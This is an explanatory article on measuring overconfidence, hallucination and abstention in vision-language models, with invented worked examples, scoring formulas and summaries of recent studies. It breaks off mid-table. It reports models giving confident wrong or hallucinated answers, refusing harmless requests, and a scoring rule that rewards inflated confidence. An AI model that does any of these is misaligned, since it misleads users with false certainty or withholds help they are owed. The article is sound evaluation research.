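# Confident answers, overconfident errors and abstentions in vision-language models

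## What a model can do with a question about an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a computer program that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. A model can answer such a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer, and researchers can give each answer a confidence score. A wrong answer with a high score is the most troublesome outcome because the reader has no prompt to check it. A model's overconfidence rate is the share of its responses that are wrong answers with high scores.

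Research on the overconfidence rate raises three questions. How do researchers define the categories, especially the threshold for "confident"? How much do the rates vary with the model, the questions and the kind of confidence score? What does a low overconfidence rate show about a model's reliability and its risk of describing things that are not in the picture?

### How text comes out of a picture

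A typical VLM has three main parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The encoder turns the image into a sequence of visual tokens, each of which is a list of numbers. Many encoders first cut the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and then process the squares together so that each token carries some context from the others (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). The projector converts these tokens into the format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model takes the image and the question as one sequence and writes its reply piece by piece. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next piece, given the image, the question and the reply so far.

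The language model has also learned strong patterns from text, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that the image outweighs them. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* with a beach scene in which women play soccer and men play volleyball. Given the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a VLM may fill the blank with "volleyball", which the words alone suggest.

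Fang and colleagues collected cases in which a model guessed wrong from the text alone and kept that answer after receiving the image, then asked it simpler questions. In such cases, the small open model Gemma 3 4B confirmed 93% of the time that the right thing was in the picture ("Is anyone playing soccer?"), but rejected false pairings ("Are the women playing volleyball?") only 16% of the time. They conclude that a model can detect the visual evidence and still answer from linguistic habit. However, the correct answer was always "yes" for questions about what was present and always "no" for false pairings, so a general tendency to say yes could explain part of the gap.

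Language habits often produce correct answers too, which makes them hard to notice. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, trace this finding to 2017, when researchers showed that models trained on an early set of image questions could answer correctly from the question text alone. Such an answer looks the same as one based on the image until the image shows something unusual. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests models on generated pictures of 91 familiar animals, each with one extra leg. If a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, it is probably relying on what it remembers about dogs.

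### One photograph, six responses

The example below uses the beach scene again, with invented replies. In it, an evaluator calls an answer confident when its score is above 80%.

| Question | Reply | Confidence | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the women playing? | Soccer | 95% | Confident correct answer |
| What are the women playing? | Soccer | 55% | Correct answer below the cut-off |
| What are the women playing? | Volleyball | 95% | Overconfident error |
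| What are the women playing? | Volleyball | 40% | Hedged error |
| Which side is winning? | The photo does not show the score | none | Justified abstention |
| What are the women playing? | I cannot tell from the photo | none | Over-abstention |

The question about the score is unanswerable because neither the image nor the text determines the answer. A model that replied "the side in red" with 95% confidence would also make an overconfident error, even if that side was winning, because it had no grounds for the claim.

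Over-abstention means abstaining on an answerable question. How much it harms the user depends on what the model would otherwise have answered, which cannot be seen from the reply. The user loses a correct answer if the model would have written "soccer", but avoids an error if it would have written "volleyball", in which case calling the abstention needless seems a bit harsh. To find out which, an evaluator has to make the model answer in a separate run.

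Some replies fit more than one category. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in text-only models, describes partial abstention, in which a model says it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. An evaluator could count such a reply as an abstention or as a hedged answer, and the choice changes the totals for both.

### Declining for lack of evidence, and refusing for safety

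Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for every refusal to answer, and they sort the reasons for it into the question itself, the model's knowledge and human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of text questions that illustrate these reasons in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous until someone adds the year of the version they mean. Nobody can name the author of the novel *Starlight Reverie*, because no such novel exists. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock is clear, and the model may have the information, but its developers may want it to refuse.

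When measuring reliability, only responses that decline to answer because the question is ambiguous or the model lacks the knowledge should count as abstentions. A refusal to explain lock-picking doesn't show whether the model can tell when it lacks evidence. Safety refusals can also be excessive. *VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven VLMs on 3,600 image-text pairs that look or read alike but differ in whether they are safe. It found major problems both with models answering hazardous requests and with models refusing harmless ones.

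The wording of a refusal may not show the reason for it. Suppose someone asks for the name of the woman with the ball, and the model replies that it cannot identify her. The photograph may not establish who she is, or the developers may have trained the model to protect strangers' privacy. If an evaluator counts every "I cannot" as abstention, a model with strict safety training may look more careful about evidence than it is.

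### Error, hallucination and overconfidence

An error is a false answer, whatever its cause. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) define hallucination in a VLM as content that the image contradicts or does not support. Their annotators labelled such passages as inventions, mischaracterizations, misread text or miscounts, and used a separate label for anything else.

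An answer can contain a hallucination and still pass as correct. Suppose a model replies that the women are playing soccer while a dog watches from a towel, and there is no dog. An evaluator who checks only the sport scores the reply as right. Errors without any misreading of the picture happen as well. If the question is which country has won the men's World Cup in the women's sport most often, a model might recognise soccer and then name Germany instead of Brazil. That is a slip of knowledge. (Mickus and colleagues would mark it all the same, since their guidelines treat factual claims that the image cannot verify as hallucinations. Other researchers could reasonably draw the boundary elsewhere.)

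Overconfidence concerns the score attached to an answer. The false answer "volleyball" is an overconfident error at 95% confidence but not at 40%. At 95% it is also an overconfident hallucination, because the image does not support it. "Germany" at 95% is a different kind of overconfident error. A model can also be overconfident overall even when most of its answers are correct, for example if its confidence averages 90% but only 70% of its answers are right.

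In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that "hallucination" should refer only to confident errors, because readers who see doubt expressed know the answer may be wrong. They count a response as confident whenever it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so the one-word answer "Volleyball" counts as confident even without a confidence score. They audited 91 papers on text-only systems with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so in their own work.

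Mickus and colleagues come close to not counting hedged false claims as hallucinations, since their annotators leave phrases such as "it looks like" unmarked. This is reasonable because users want models to hedge. But if hedged claims were never counted, a model that put "it looks like" before every false description would have a hallucination rate of zero. Recording the false content and the confidence separately avoids this problem, and some evidence suggests that the two vary separately. In text-only models, *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of hallucinations on questions where the model had the relevant knowledge, and low certainty in many correct answers.

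### Where a confidence score comes from

Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, compare three ways to obtain a confidence score. The simplest is verbalized confidence, which means asking the model to state its confidence in words or as a number, either with its answer or in a second round afterwards. This takes little computation and works on any model, including commercial ones that hide their internals, but the model has to return a usable score. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, got a readable number out of the small model SmolVLM in only one of five trial attempts. Studies need a rule for missing scores, and the choice of rule can affect their results. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, enter 50 out of 100 when a model omits the number, which would put any error with a missing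 score below most cut-offs for "confident".

Internal confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Ferdous takes their mean,

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $x$ is the image and question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it and $T$ is the number of tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.75. The score costs almost nothing to compute if the developer exposes the probabilities. Its weakness, as Ding and colleagues note, is that it measures confidence in the wording. A model that splits its probability evenly between "soccer" and "football" looks unsure, though both words name the same sport.

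Agreement among repeated answers measures confidence without depending on how the answers are worded. Ding and colleagues generate one reference answer with random sampling switched off, then ten more with it switched on, and use a small language model to judge which of the ten mean the same as the reference. Seven matches out of ten give a score of 0.7. The method requires many answers per question, and its scale is coarse, since ten samples allow only eleven different scores. It also cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

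These scores can differ for a single reply. "Soccer" could come with a stated confidence of 95%, a token probability of 0.75 and an agreement of 0.7, which would make it confident by the stated number but not by the other two. Dang and colleagues found that stated and token confidence often differ in multimodal models. An overconfidence rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which score it is based on.

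### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. It is calibrated if answers with a score of 70% are correct about 70% of the time. It discriminates if correct answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) computes it for VLMs by sorting answers into ten equal-width bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

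$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 at 95% confidence and 40 at 65%. If 48 of the 60 are correct, accuracy in that bin is 80% and the gap is 0.15. If 26 of the 40 are correct, accuracy is 65% and the gap is zero. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where zero would be perfect.

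The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for stated and agreement scores, which often do not work as literal probabilities.

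A model can have a very low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right. If it assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 90 right, its ECE is zero. But because all the answers have the same confidence, the AUROC is 0.5 and no cut-off can separate the ten errors from the rest.

Ferdous found something close to this in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about photographs of food. The model's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. On clean images, its accuracy was 99% and calibration error was low for both stated confidence and token probability, but the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability. With about 100 questions, 99% accuracy means roughly one wrong answer, so this comparison is very weak evidence. The result for images shrunk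 to 15% of their size and enlarged again is slightly more reliable, with about eight errors and AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.95, but it still comes from one author's test of a very small model.

Improving calibration does not necessarily improve the ranking. Dang and colleagues include a step that shifts all of a model's scores in the same direction until average confidence equals accuracy, which by design leaves the order of the answers unchanged. For example, a model that states 90% confidence on all 100 answers and gets 70 right would have an ECE of 0.20 and, with a cut-off of 80%, an overconfidence rate of 30% of all responses. Shifting every score down to 70% would reduce both measures to zero, but the model would still make the same 30 errors, and its scores would still not distinguish them from the correct answers.

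## How responses are sorted and counted

An overconfidence rate is the number of overconfident errors divided by the number of responses, counting either all of the model's responses or only some of them. The number of overconfident errors depends on where the evaluator sets the cut-off for "confident" and how the evaluator recognises an abstention. Researchers make these choices differently, so two studies could report very different rates for the same replies.

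### One set of replies, five overconfidence rates

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 questions about images, 800 of them answerable and 200 unanswerable. The rest of this section uses the invented results below.

| Questions | Response | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 470 | 50 | 520 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 120 | 80 | 200 |
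| Answerable | Abstention | – | – | 80 |
| Unanswerable | Answer | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Unanswerable | Abstention | – | – | 90 |

Every answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. The model therefore makes 310 errors, of which 190 are overconfident (120 + 70) and 120 are hedged (80 + 40). The evaluator can calculate the rate of overconfident errors in at least five ways.

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate | Meaning |
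|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 190 / 1,000 | 19.0% | How often a question leads to a confident error |
| All answers | 190 / 830 | 22.9% | How often an answer is a confident error |
| Confident answers | 190 / 660 | 28.8% | How often a confident answer is wrong |
| Wrong answers | 190 / 310 | 61.3% | How often a wrong answer is confident |
| Unanswerable questions | 70 / 200 | 35.0% | How often the model confidently answers a question that it cannot settle |

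Someone deciding whether to trust a confident answer needs the 28.8%. The 61.3% is easy to mistake for it, but it describes only the errors and depends heavily on how many hedged errors the model makes. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests multimodal models on corrupted inputs, defines its overconfident error rate this way, as the fraction of incorrect answers that have high confidence. If the model in the example learned to answer the 80 hedged answerable questions correctly, this rate would rise from 61.3% to 82.6% (190 / 230), even though the model would have improved and made no new confident errors.

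The overall rate of confident errors also depends on the mix of questions. The model makes confident errors on 15% of the answerable questions and 35% of the unanswerable ones. The overall rate is 19% because most of the questions are answerable. With equal numbers of both kinds and the same error rates, it would be 25%.

### Three schemes for sorting responses

The simplest scheme sorts responses into correct, wrong and abstained. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) sets up the task this way, letting a model either answer each question or decline. The scheme ignores confidence and doesn't separate justified abstentions from over-abstentions.

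Some studies count correct abstentions toward accuracy, including *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), which used only text questions. By this definition, the model in the example would have an accuracy of 61%, although it answered only 52% of the questions correctly. The same study defines "hallucination rate" as how often a model answers when it should have abstained. None of the 200 wrong answers to answerable questions would then count as a hallucination, even if the model had invented an object in every one.

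*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) sorts responses into four categories by correctness and confidence, for questions on which a model seems to make little use of the image. To find these questions, Zhang blurs the part of the picture that each question is about, measures how much the model's output probabilities change, and takes the fifth of the questions with the smallest change. Zhang calls a confident correct answer "lucky", an unsure correct answer a "cautious win", an unsure wrong answer "the abstention target", and a confident wrong answer "confidently wrong while ignoring vision". These names suit only this group of questions, because a confident correct answer to an ordinary question may well come from the picture. The scheme also has no category for abstentions, so it would leave out 170 of the 1,000 responses in the example.

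In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) use answerability to sort each response into one of five categories. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions, about 45% of which are unanswerable because the researchers altered the image, the document or the question.

| MM-AQA category | Meaning | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP) | Correct answer to an answerable question | 520 |
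| False positive (FP) | Wrong answer to an answerable question | 200 |
| False negative (FN) | Abstention on an answerable question | 80 |
| True negative (TN) | Abstention on an unanswerable question | 90 |
| Answer on unanswerable (AU) | Any answer to an unanswerable question | 110 |

They then calculate accuracy on answerable questions (AAC), accuracy on unanswerable questions (UAC) and the abstention rate (AR), where $N$ is the total number of responses:

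$$\text{AAC} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{UAC} = \frac{TN}{TN+AU}, \qquad \text{AR} = \frac{FN+TN}{N}.$$

The model in the example has an AAC of 65% (520 / 800), a UAC of 45% (90 / 200) and an AR of 17% (170 / 1,000).

The paper's prose defines a false negative as an abstention on an *unanswerable* question, which contradicts these formulas. That definition cannot be right, because the denominator of AAC should contain only answerable questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues give this denominator as 300 for one part of the benchmark, which is the number of answerable questions in that part. In their appendix, they also link a high count of false negatives to over-abstention, and set the count to zero for an ideal expert who answers whenever the evidence is there. The table above therefore follows the formulas.

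Madhusudhan and colleagues combine the five counts in a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), on which random abstention scores zero:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - (FP+AU) \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP+AU)(TP+FN)(TN+FP+AU)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The example scores 0.12 on this version of MCC, which can fall even when a model makes fewer errors. Suppose the model declines 50 of the answerable questions that it used to answer wrongly. Users get 50 fewer errors and lose no correct answers. AAC stays at 65%, because a wrong answer and an abstention both count as failures on an answerable question. MCC falls to 0.07, because the formula penalises the new abstentions more than it rewards the avoided errors. Someone who wants to reduce overconfident errors would probably prefer the more careful model.

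The three schemes look like this when applied to the same 1,000 responses:

| Scheme | Categories and counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way | Correct 520, wrong 310, abstained 170 | Confidence and answerability |
| Correctness by confidence | Correct: 470 confident, 50 unsure. Wrong: 190 confident, 120 unsure | Abstentions and answerability |
| MM-AQA | Answerable: 520 correct, 200 wrong, 80 abstained. Unanswerable: 90 abstained, 110 answered | Confidence |

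Only a table that records answerability, correctness, confidence and abstention together, like the one at the start of this section, has enough information to recover the rest.

*Confident but Unreliable* (2026), an audit of six VLMs on brain scans, shows why a single score can mislead. The open model Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate on multiple-choice questions and abstained most often when the image did not show a brain. But it was also among the most overconfident when wrong, and it had the second-highest rate of hallucinated findings.

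None of these schemes uses "confident correct", "overconfident hallucination" and "safe abstention" together as its labels. A report that did would have to define them, because the words alone are ambiguous. "Safe abstention" could mean the 90 justified abstentions in the example or all 170 abstentions. "Overconfident hallucination" could mean the 70 confident answers to unanswerable questions, those 70 plus whichever of the other 120 overconfident errors the evaluator finds misdescribe the picture, or all 190.

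### Coverage, selective risk and the cost of an error

The schemes above describe what a model did. Someone who wants to use the model also has to decide which of its answers to accept. Whitehead and colleagues describe this decision with a selection function $g$, which equals 1 when the model's confidence in an answer reaches a threshold and 0 when it does not. If $g$ is 0, the user sees an abstention instead of the answer. Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

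$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(1-\text{Acc}(x_i)\bigr)\,g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is an image with its question, $n$ is the number of questions and Acc is the credit for the answer, from 0 to 1. In the example, the model answers 830 questions and gets 310 of them wrong, so its coverage is 83% and its selective risk is 37.3%. If the evaluator withholds every answer whose confidence is below the cut-off, coverage falls to 66% and selective risk to 28.8%. This selective risk equals the overconfidence rate among confident answers, because every remaining error is an overconfident one.

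Credit can be partial because people often describe the same picture differently. Whitehead and colleagues use a set of questions with ten human answers each. A model's answer gets full credit if it matches at least four of them, 0.9 if it matches three, 0.6 if it matches two and 0.3 if it matches one.

Raising the threshold usually reduces both risk and coverage, so neither number means much without the other. Whitehead and colleagues therefore report the largest coverage that a model can reach at a given risk. Their best models had an accuracy of over 70%, but could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions at 1% risk when the models' own probabilities were used as confidence scores. The trade-off also changes with the quality of the evidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), error stayed at 9% when the video was degraded, but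 coverage at the same threshold fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

How much coverage someone should give up depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Whitehead and colleagues build this into a measure called effective reliability, which charges a cost $c$ for each entirely wrong answer and nothing for an abstention:

$$\Phi_c(x) = \begin{cases} \text{Acc}(x) & \text{if the model answers and } \text{Acc}(x) > 0,\\ -c & \text{if the model answers and } \text{Acc}(x) = 0,\\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains.}\end{cases}$$

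The final score is the average over all questions. Whitehead and colleagues report it for penalties of 1, 10 and 100. The table shows how three policies would score in the example if every answer earned either full credit or none.

| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost 1 | Cost 10 | Cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show every answer | 83% | 37.3% | 0.21 | −2.58 | −30.48 |
| Show only confident answers | 66% | 28.8% | 0.28 | −1.43 | −18.53 |
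| Show no answers | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Withholding the less confident answers helps at every penalty, but at a penalty of 10 the user would be better off without the model. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and a wrong answer carries a penalty of $c$, the expected score is $p - c(1-p)$. This is positive only when $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$, so the model should answer only above that threshold, which is 50% at a penalty of 1, about 91% at 10 and about 99% at 100. A sensible cut-off for "confident" therefore depends on what the answer is for, provided that the confidence scores are calibrated.

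A model that abstained exactly when it would otherwise be wrong would have an effective reliability equal to its ordinary accuracy, whatever the cost. This is the best possible result for a given set of answers. Effective reliability handles over-abstention sensibly, since a needless abstention costs the user the credit for a correct answer and nothing more. It would also reward the more careful model that MCC marked down: with 50 fewer errors, the score at a cost of 1 would rise from 0.21 to 0.26. (One quirk is that an answer that matches a single human annotator earns 0.3 at any cost, even if the other nine disagree with it.)

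Effective reliability penalizes hedged and overconfident errors equally. In *Certainly Uncertain*, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) propose confidence-weighted accuracy, which takes confidence into account. A fully correct answer adds the model's confidence to the score and a wrong answer subtracts it, so an error at 95% confidence lowers the score by 0.95 and one at 40% lowers it by 0.40. A correct "I don't know" receives credit like any other correct answer. They get the confidence by asking the model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

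Across the model variants that Chandu and colleagues compared, the score tended to be higher when expected calibration error was lower. But a model can raise its score by overstating its confidence. If a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question and gives confidence $P$ each time, its expected score is $0.6P - 0.4P = 0.2P$, which is highest when $P$ is 100%. Training a model to maximise this score would therefore teach it to report 100% confidence whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

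### Where the line for "confident" falls

A fixed cut-off is the easiest rule to understand. An evaluator might count an answer as confident if the model rates its confidence above 80%, or ask the model for a word instead of a number. *Modality Fault Lines* asks for "low", "medium" or "high" and counts only "high" as confident. The rule is the same for every model, but models use the scale differently. If one model writes "high" after nearly every answer and another rarely does, the comparison will partly reflect how they express confidence.

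Splitting the scores at the model's own median removes this difference. Zhang calls an answer confident if its score is above the model's median on that benchmark. About half of all answers are then confident by definition, unless many scores are tied, so their number does not indicate whether the model is overconfident overall. An answer at 90% counts as unsure if the median is 95%, and an answer at 55% counts as confident if the median is 50%. A median split is useful for finding a model's relatively confident errors, but its rates are hard to compare with those from a fixed cut-off.

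Some cut-offs are much lower than the word "confident" suggests. In its analysis of failures, *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) classes wrong answers scored above 0.40 as high-confidence and correct answers scored below 0.50 as low-confidence. An answer scored 0.45 is therefore high-confidence if it is wrong and low-confidence if it is right. This overlap is harmless here because the aim was to collect examples of two kinds of failure and look for their causes. But a rate of confident errors calculated with the 0.40 cut-off would include many errors that most people would call hedged.

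An evaluator who recalibrates the scores also has to reset any fixed cut-off. In an example from *Hallucination-Aware Calibration* that used questions about medical images, a standard correction turned stated confidences between 0.85 and 1.00 into scores between 0.14 and 0.78, so none of the answers would still count as confident at a cut-off of 0.80.

The data used to choose the cut-off can also affect the results. Whitehead and colleagues choose the cut-off for effective reliability on a separate set of questions. In one of their tests, Madhusudhan and colleagues ask models for a confidence score from 1 to 5 and count any answer with a score of 3 or less as an abstention. They chose 3 because, of the cut-offs from 1 to 4, it gave the best combined MCC on the benchmark itself. Choosing it this way probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new questions. The best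 cut-off for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1 on the exam questions and 4 on the long documents, so a cut-off that works on one type of question may work badly on another.

Treating unsure answers as abstentions also changes what the accuracy figures mean. If the evaluator in the example did this, the 50 unsure correct answers and 80 hedged errors on answerable questions would become over-abstentions, and the 40 hedged answers to unanswerable questions would become justified abstentions. UAC would rise from 45% to 65%, AAC would fall from 65% to 58.8% and the abstention rate would double to 34%. A reader might conclude that the model declines a third of all questions, when it wrote an answer to half of those. The new figures fairly describe a system that hides unsure answers from its users, but not the model's own replies.

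### How evaluators recognise an abstention

The simplest way to find abstentions is to search for typical phrases. Madhusudhan and colleagues check each response against a wide list of them, ignoring capitalization. This takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but it can mistake answers for abstentions and miss real abstentions. A list that contains "unclear" would catch "It is unclear who took the photo, but the women are playing soccer", which is a correct answer. The same list might miss "The scoreboard is outside the frame", which is an abstention. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* uses a stricter rule and counts a response as an abstention only if it begins with the word ABSTAIN. This rule would rarely mistake an answer for an abstention, but it would miss responses in which a model declined in its own words.

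Evaluators can avoid the problem of wording by offering abstention as one of the choices, which makes responses easy to sort. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which combines video, sound and text, includes an abstention option in every question, and human annotators decide when it is the right choice. However, the results do not show whether a model would have abstained if the option had not been listed. A model that guesses at random among five choices will also abstain 20% of the time, which can be mistaken for caution.

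The meaning of the abstention option also matters. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested language models on written clinical questions with the correct answer removed from the list, and counted a response as an abstention if the model chose "insufficient information". But the description of the patient may still be enough to work out the correct answer. A model that did so would have no accurate choice unless the list also included "none of the above". If it then picked the closest remaining answer, the evaluator would record a failure to abstain, even though the model had enough information to answer the question.

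A judge model, a second language model that classifies the replies, can handle varied wording. Chandu and colleagues use one because a reply can express "I don't know" through a direct statement, a follow-up question or a reasonable guess. Their judge first checks whether the reply or the reference answer amounts to "I don't know". If either does, the reply counts as correct only if both do. Otherwise, the judge compares the two answers and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

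The judge catches abstentions that a list of phrases would miss, but it has to decide whether a cautious reply is an answer or an abstention. For example, when asked what the women on the beach are playing, a model might reply "Probably soccer, though I can't be certain". This is correct if the judge classifies it as an answer, but an over-abstention that scores zero if the judge classifies it as "I don't know". Human labels for a sample of such replies would show whether the judge too often counts them as answers or as abstentions.

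Some studies define abstention in unusual ways. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) asks each question twice, once normally and once with an instruction that stresses safety. It counts a question as "abstained" only if the model answers it the first time and declines it the second. Questions that the model declines both times count as neither "abstained" nor "answered", so the number of "abstained" questions shows the effect of the instruction, not how often the model declines. *Modality Fault Lines* analyses abstentions and refusals together with invalid outputs, which makes it harder to tell a model that recognises missing evidence from one that fails to follow the required format.

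Mistakes in detecting abstentions can also change the overconfidence rate. Suppose a list of phrases misses 30 of the 90 justified abstentions in the example. The evaluator would record 140 answers to unanswerable questions instead of 110, and UAC would fall from 45% to 30%. If the model had also stated 95% confidence in each of those 30 replies, meaning that it was sure the picture did not settle the question, these correct abstentions would all count as overconfident errors. The overconfidence rate would then rise from 19% to 22% of all responses.

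## What a low overconfidence rate can mean, by arithmetic

A model can have a low overconfidence rate because it makes few errors, answers few questions or expresses doubt about most of its wrong answers. These models would be very different to use, but the rate alone does not distinguish them.

### Three factors in one rate

Suppose a model receives $N$ questions, answers $A$ of them and gets $W$ of those answers wrong, and $O$ of the wrong answers are overconfident errors. Then

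$$\frac{O}{N} = \frac{A}{N} \times \frac{W}{A} \times \frac{O}{W}.$$

The first factor is coverage, the second is selective risk, and the third is the share of wrong answers that the model gives confidently. The identity holds for any model and any cut-off because $A$ and $W$ cancel. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the product is 83% × 37.3% × 61.3% = 19%.

The three invented models below all have an overconfidence rate of 5%. The counts are per 1,000 questions.

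| Model | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers given confidently | Correct | Confident errors | Hedged errors | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100% | 6% | 83% | 940 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Quiet | 20% | 30% | 83% | 140 | 50 | 10 | 800 |
| Hedging | 100% | 40% | 12.5% | 600 | 50 | 350 | 0 |

The accurate model answers every question, and 94% of its answers are right. The quiet model answers only one question in five, and a quarter of those answers are confident errors (50 / 200). Its 5% overconfidence rate is a share of all questions, including those it didn't answer, so it is far lower than the error rate among the answers a user sees.

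The hedging model is harder to judge because the identity doesn't include how many correct answers are confident. The overconfidence rate is 5% whether the model is confident about all 600 of its correct answers or only some of them. If it is confident about all 600, every hedged answer is wrong, and a user who ignores the hedged answers is left with 650, of which 7.7% are wrong. If it is confident about only an eighth of its correct answers, the same share as of its wrong answers, the user is left with 125, of which 40% are wrong, and the hedges carry no information.

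*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on text questions about little-known facts. With a plain prompt, the model answered 97% of the questions and got 53.3% of those answers wrong, so it answered 51.7% of all questions wrongly. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% and got 22.0% of those wrong, which is 6.4% of all questions. If the error rate among its answers had stayed at 53.3%, the drop in coverage alone would have cut the share of all questions answered wrongly to 15.5%.

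The improvement came with fewer correct answers. Zong and colleagues made the model guess after each abstention and found that it had withheld 88% of its errors, but also 53% of the answers it would have got right.

### The mix of questions

Suppose a model makes confident errors on 2% of answerable questions and 35% of unanswerable ones. If a share $u$ of the questions is unanswerable, its overall rate is

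$$0.02\,(1-u) + 0.35\,u.$$

The model's overconfidence rate is 2% on a benchmark without unanswerable questions. The rate rises to 11.9% if unanswerable questions make up 30% of the benchmark, and would be about 17% if they made up 45%, as they do in MM-AQA.

The share of unanswerable questions can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model has an overconfidence rate of 6% on answerable questions and 10% on unanswerable ones. Its rate is three times the first model's on answerable questions alone, but when 30% of the questions are unanswerable, its overall rate is 7.2%, which is clearly better than the first model's. The two models have equal rates when about 14% of the questions are unanswerable. People who photograph a blurred label often can't tell beforehand whether the picture contains the answer, so a benchmark that leaves out unanswerable questions may rank the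 wrong model higher for them.

The 35% is invented, but models try to answer unanswerable questions at similar rates. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on text questions. They compared each model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention. The answer word scored higher on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. These figures are not overconfidence rates, because they include answers that the models might have gone on to hedge.

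### How many trials a low rate needs

A model that makes no overconfident errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true rate is $r$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-r)^n$. With 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

Observing no confident errors in 300 trials rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, a service that handles 10,000 questions a day could still produce 100 confident errors daily. The upper limit after $n$ trials without a confident error is about $3/n$, which is nearly 10% for 30 trials and about 0.1% for 3,000.

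The relevant number of trials may be much smaller than the size of the test. If the model answered only 60 of the 300 questions, the upper limit on the rate among those answers is about 5%. If only 30 of the questions were unanswerable, its rate on those could be nearly 10%. Several questions about the same picture also provide less evidence than the same number about different pictures, because one misreading can make all the answers wrong.

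Small tests are also imprecise when errors do occur. Five overconfident errors in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate from roughly 2% to 11%, a range too wide to distinguish most models. None of these limits apply if the test questions are easier than the ones users ask.

### The same accuracy with twice the errors

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case in which accuracy does not show a difference in errors. Each prompt in this text-only benchmark requests a 200-word overview of a person, place or work from the database Wikidata, including three particular facts. A first filter labels each reply as a match to a reference description of the subject, a hallucination if it does not match, or an abstention.

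| Model | Match | Hallucination | Abstention | Hallucination among non-abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
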